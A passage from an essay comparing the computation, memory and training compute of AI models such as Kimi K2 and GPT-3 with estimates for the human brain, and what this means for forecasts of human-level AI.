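These comparisons may be unfair to whales and elephants, whose bodies and surroundings give them little use for human skills. Human ability also depends on language and on what earlier generations discovered, so it can change enormously while the brain's energy use stays the same. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, which presumably used about as much energy, but none of them could solve an equation.

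Comparing programs with animals is no easier. The AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked in 2018 that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Byrnes gives rough figures of under 50 million weights for the program and about a billion synapses for a honey bee. *On AI and Compute* puts this family of programs level with a blackbird because it counts the operations used in training. AlphaGo Zero took about 10^23, roughly what a blackbird's brain would do in 18 years at 10^14 FLOP/s. One reader objected that a blackbird copes with the real world and learns to do so without millions of practice games. The program's ranking depends on whether one counts weights or training operations, and it can't do what either a bee or a blackbird does.

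### Counting the operations in a language model

Language models allow a more direct test, because anyone can calculate how much computing an open-weight model uses. For each token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a total, so

FLOP/s = 2 × active weights × tokens per second

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. At 50 tokens a second,

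2 × 32 × 10^9 × 50 = 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is about a 300th of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and a third of the range's lower end. The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The model also writes much faster than a person talks. At 200 words a minute and two tokens per word, it would need only about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

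The mathematics problems that Luo and colleagues gave their model allow the same comparison for a whole task. If the model used all 27 billion of its weights for each of the 10,500 tokens it wrote per problem, then

model: 2 × 27 × 10^9 × 10,500 ≈ 5.7 × 10^14 FLOPs

student: 10^15 × 720 seconds = 7.2 × 10^17 FLOPs

The model did about 1/1,300 as many operations as a student's brain would in the 12 minutes allowed. Yet on a busy server it would have used roughly as much energy as the brain. If Carlsmith's estimate is anywhere near right, two systems can use the same energy while differing a thousandfold in how much computing they do.

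Models of this size can write fluently in many languages, solve competition problems and repair real software. But they don't control a body, and their weights normally stay fixed after training, so they can't build up experience as an employee does. The best commercial agent failed on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. One explanation for the small operation count is that these models do only part of what a brain does.

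Byrnes guesses that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores the sort of knowledge found in a language model. If a tenth of the brain's computing goes to such work, that share is 10^14 FLOP/s by Carlsmith's estimate, which is still 30 times what Kimi K2 uses at 50 tokens a second. The remaining gap could mean that the model's software is more efficient, that the brain does fewer useful operations than Carlsmith thought, or that language draws on much more than a tenth of the brain.

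Byrnes made his own comparison with GPT-3, using a lower estimate for the brain. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex performs 10^13 FLOP/s and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which comes to 3 × 10^12 operations. He estimated that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10^11 operations, a tenth as many. But GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so at two operations per weight the forward pass alone takes 3.5 × 10^11, and the two passes together take about 10^12. GPT-3 therefore uses about a third as many operations as the brain rather than a tenth, and that difference means little when nobody knows how many passes equal a thought.

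The comparison looks very different when it includes learning. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per active weight per token.

| | Kimi K2 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Weights or synapses | 10^12 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Learning | 3 × 10^24 FLOPs | 10^24 FLOPs in 30 years |
| Words met while learning | About 8 trillion | At most about 2 billion |

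The last figure for the brain assumes that someone hears 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 30 years. The model runs on far less computing than the brain, but training it took about three times as much computing and thousands of times as many words. Forecasters would have expected such a model much too early if they had considered only the computing needed to run it, and too late if they had assumed it needed 10^15 FLOP/s for inference.

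This evidence refutes the idea that machines must match the brain's computing before they can do demanding intellectual work. It doesn't refute the claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for human-level AI, because success with less computing doesn't show that more would be insufficient. Whether machines need as much computing as the brain to do everything a person can do is still open. Anyone who thinks they do should name in advance the abilities that require it. Otherwise, each time a small model masters another task, they can say that the task never needed a whole brain.

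### Why AI could need more than a brain

Early human-level systems could also use more computing than a brain. Byrnes's biggest doubt about his own estimate is that researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of work, and use larger models to compensate. Kokotajlo expects extra computing to help in this way, because a designer with ten times as much computing can succeed with a worse design.

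Running brain-like networks on current chips takes extra computation. Each neuron connects to only a few thousand others, whereas AI chips work best on full blocks of numbers. A program that filled in the missing connections with zeros would spend most of its operations on those zeros.

Memory might be the tighter limit. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which a gaming computer could hold. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. But Byrnes admits that the number of synapses may be the right comparison, in which case AI could need 10 to 100 terabytes. Moravec allowed for 100 terabytes, and even 10 is far more than one AI chip can hold.

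People can also raise the total by running many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies of a model like Kimi K2 working on one problem would together use 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about three times Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. A company might pay for that if the copies finished in an hour what would take one person a month.
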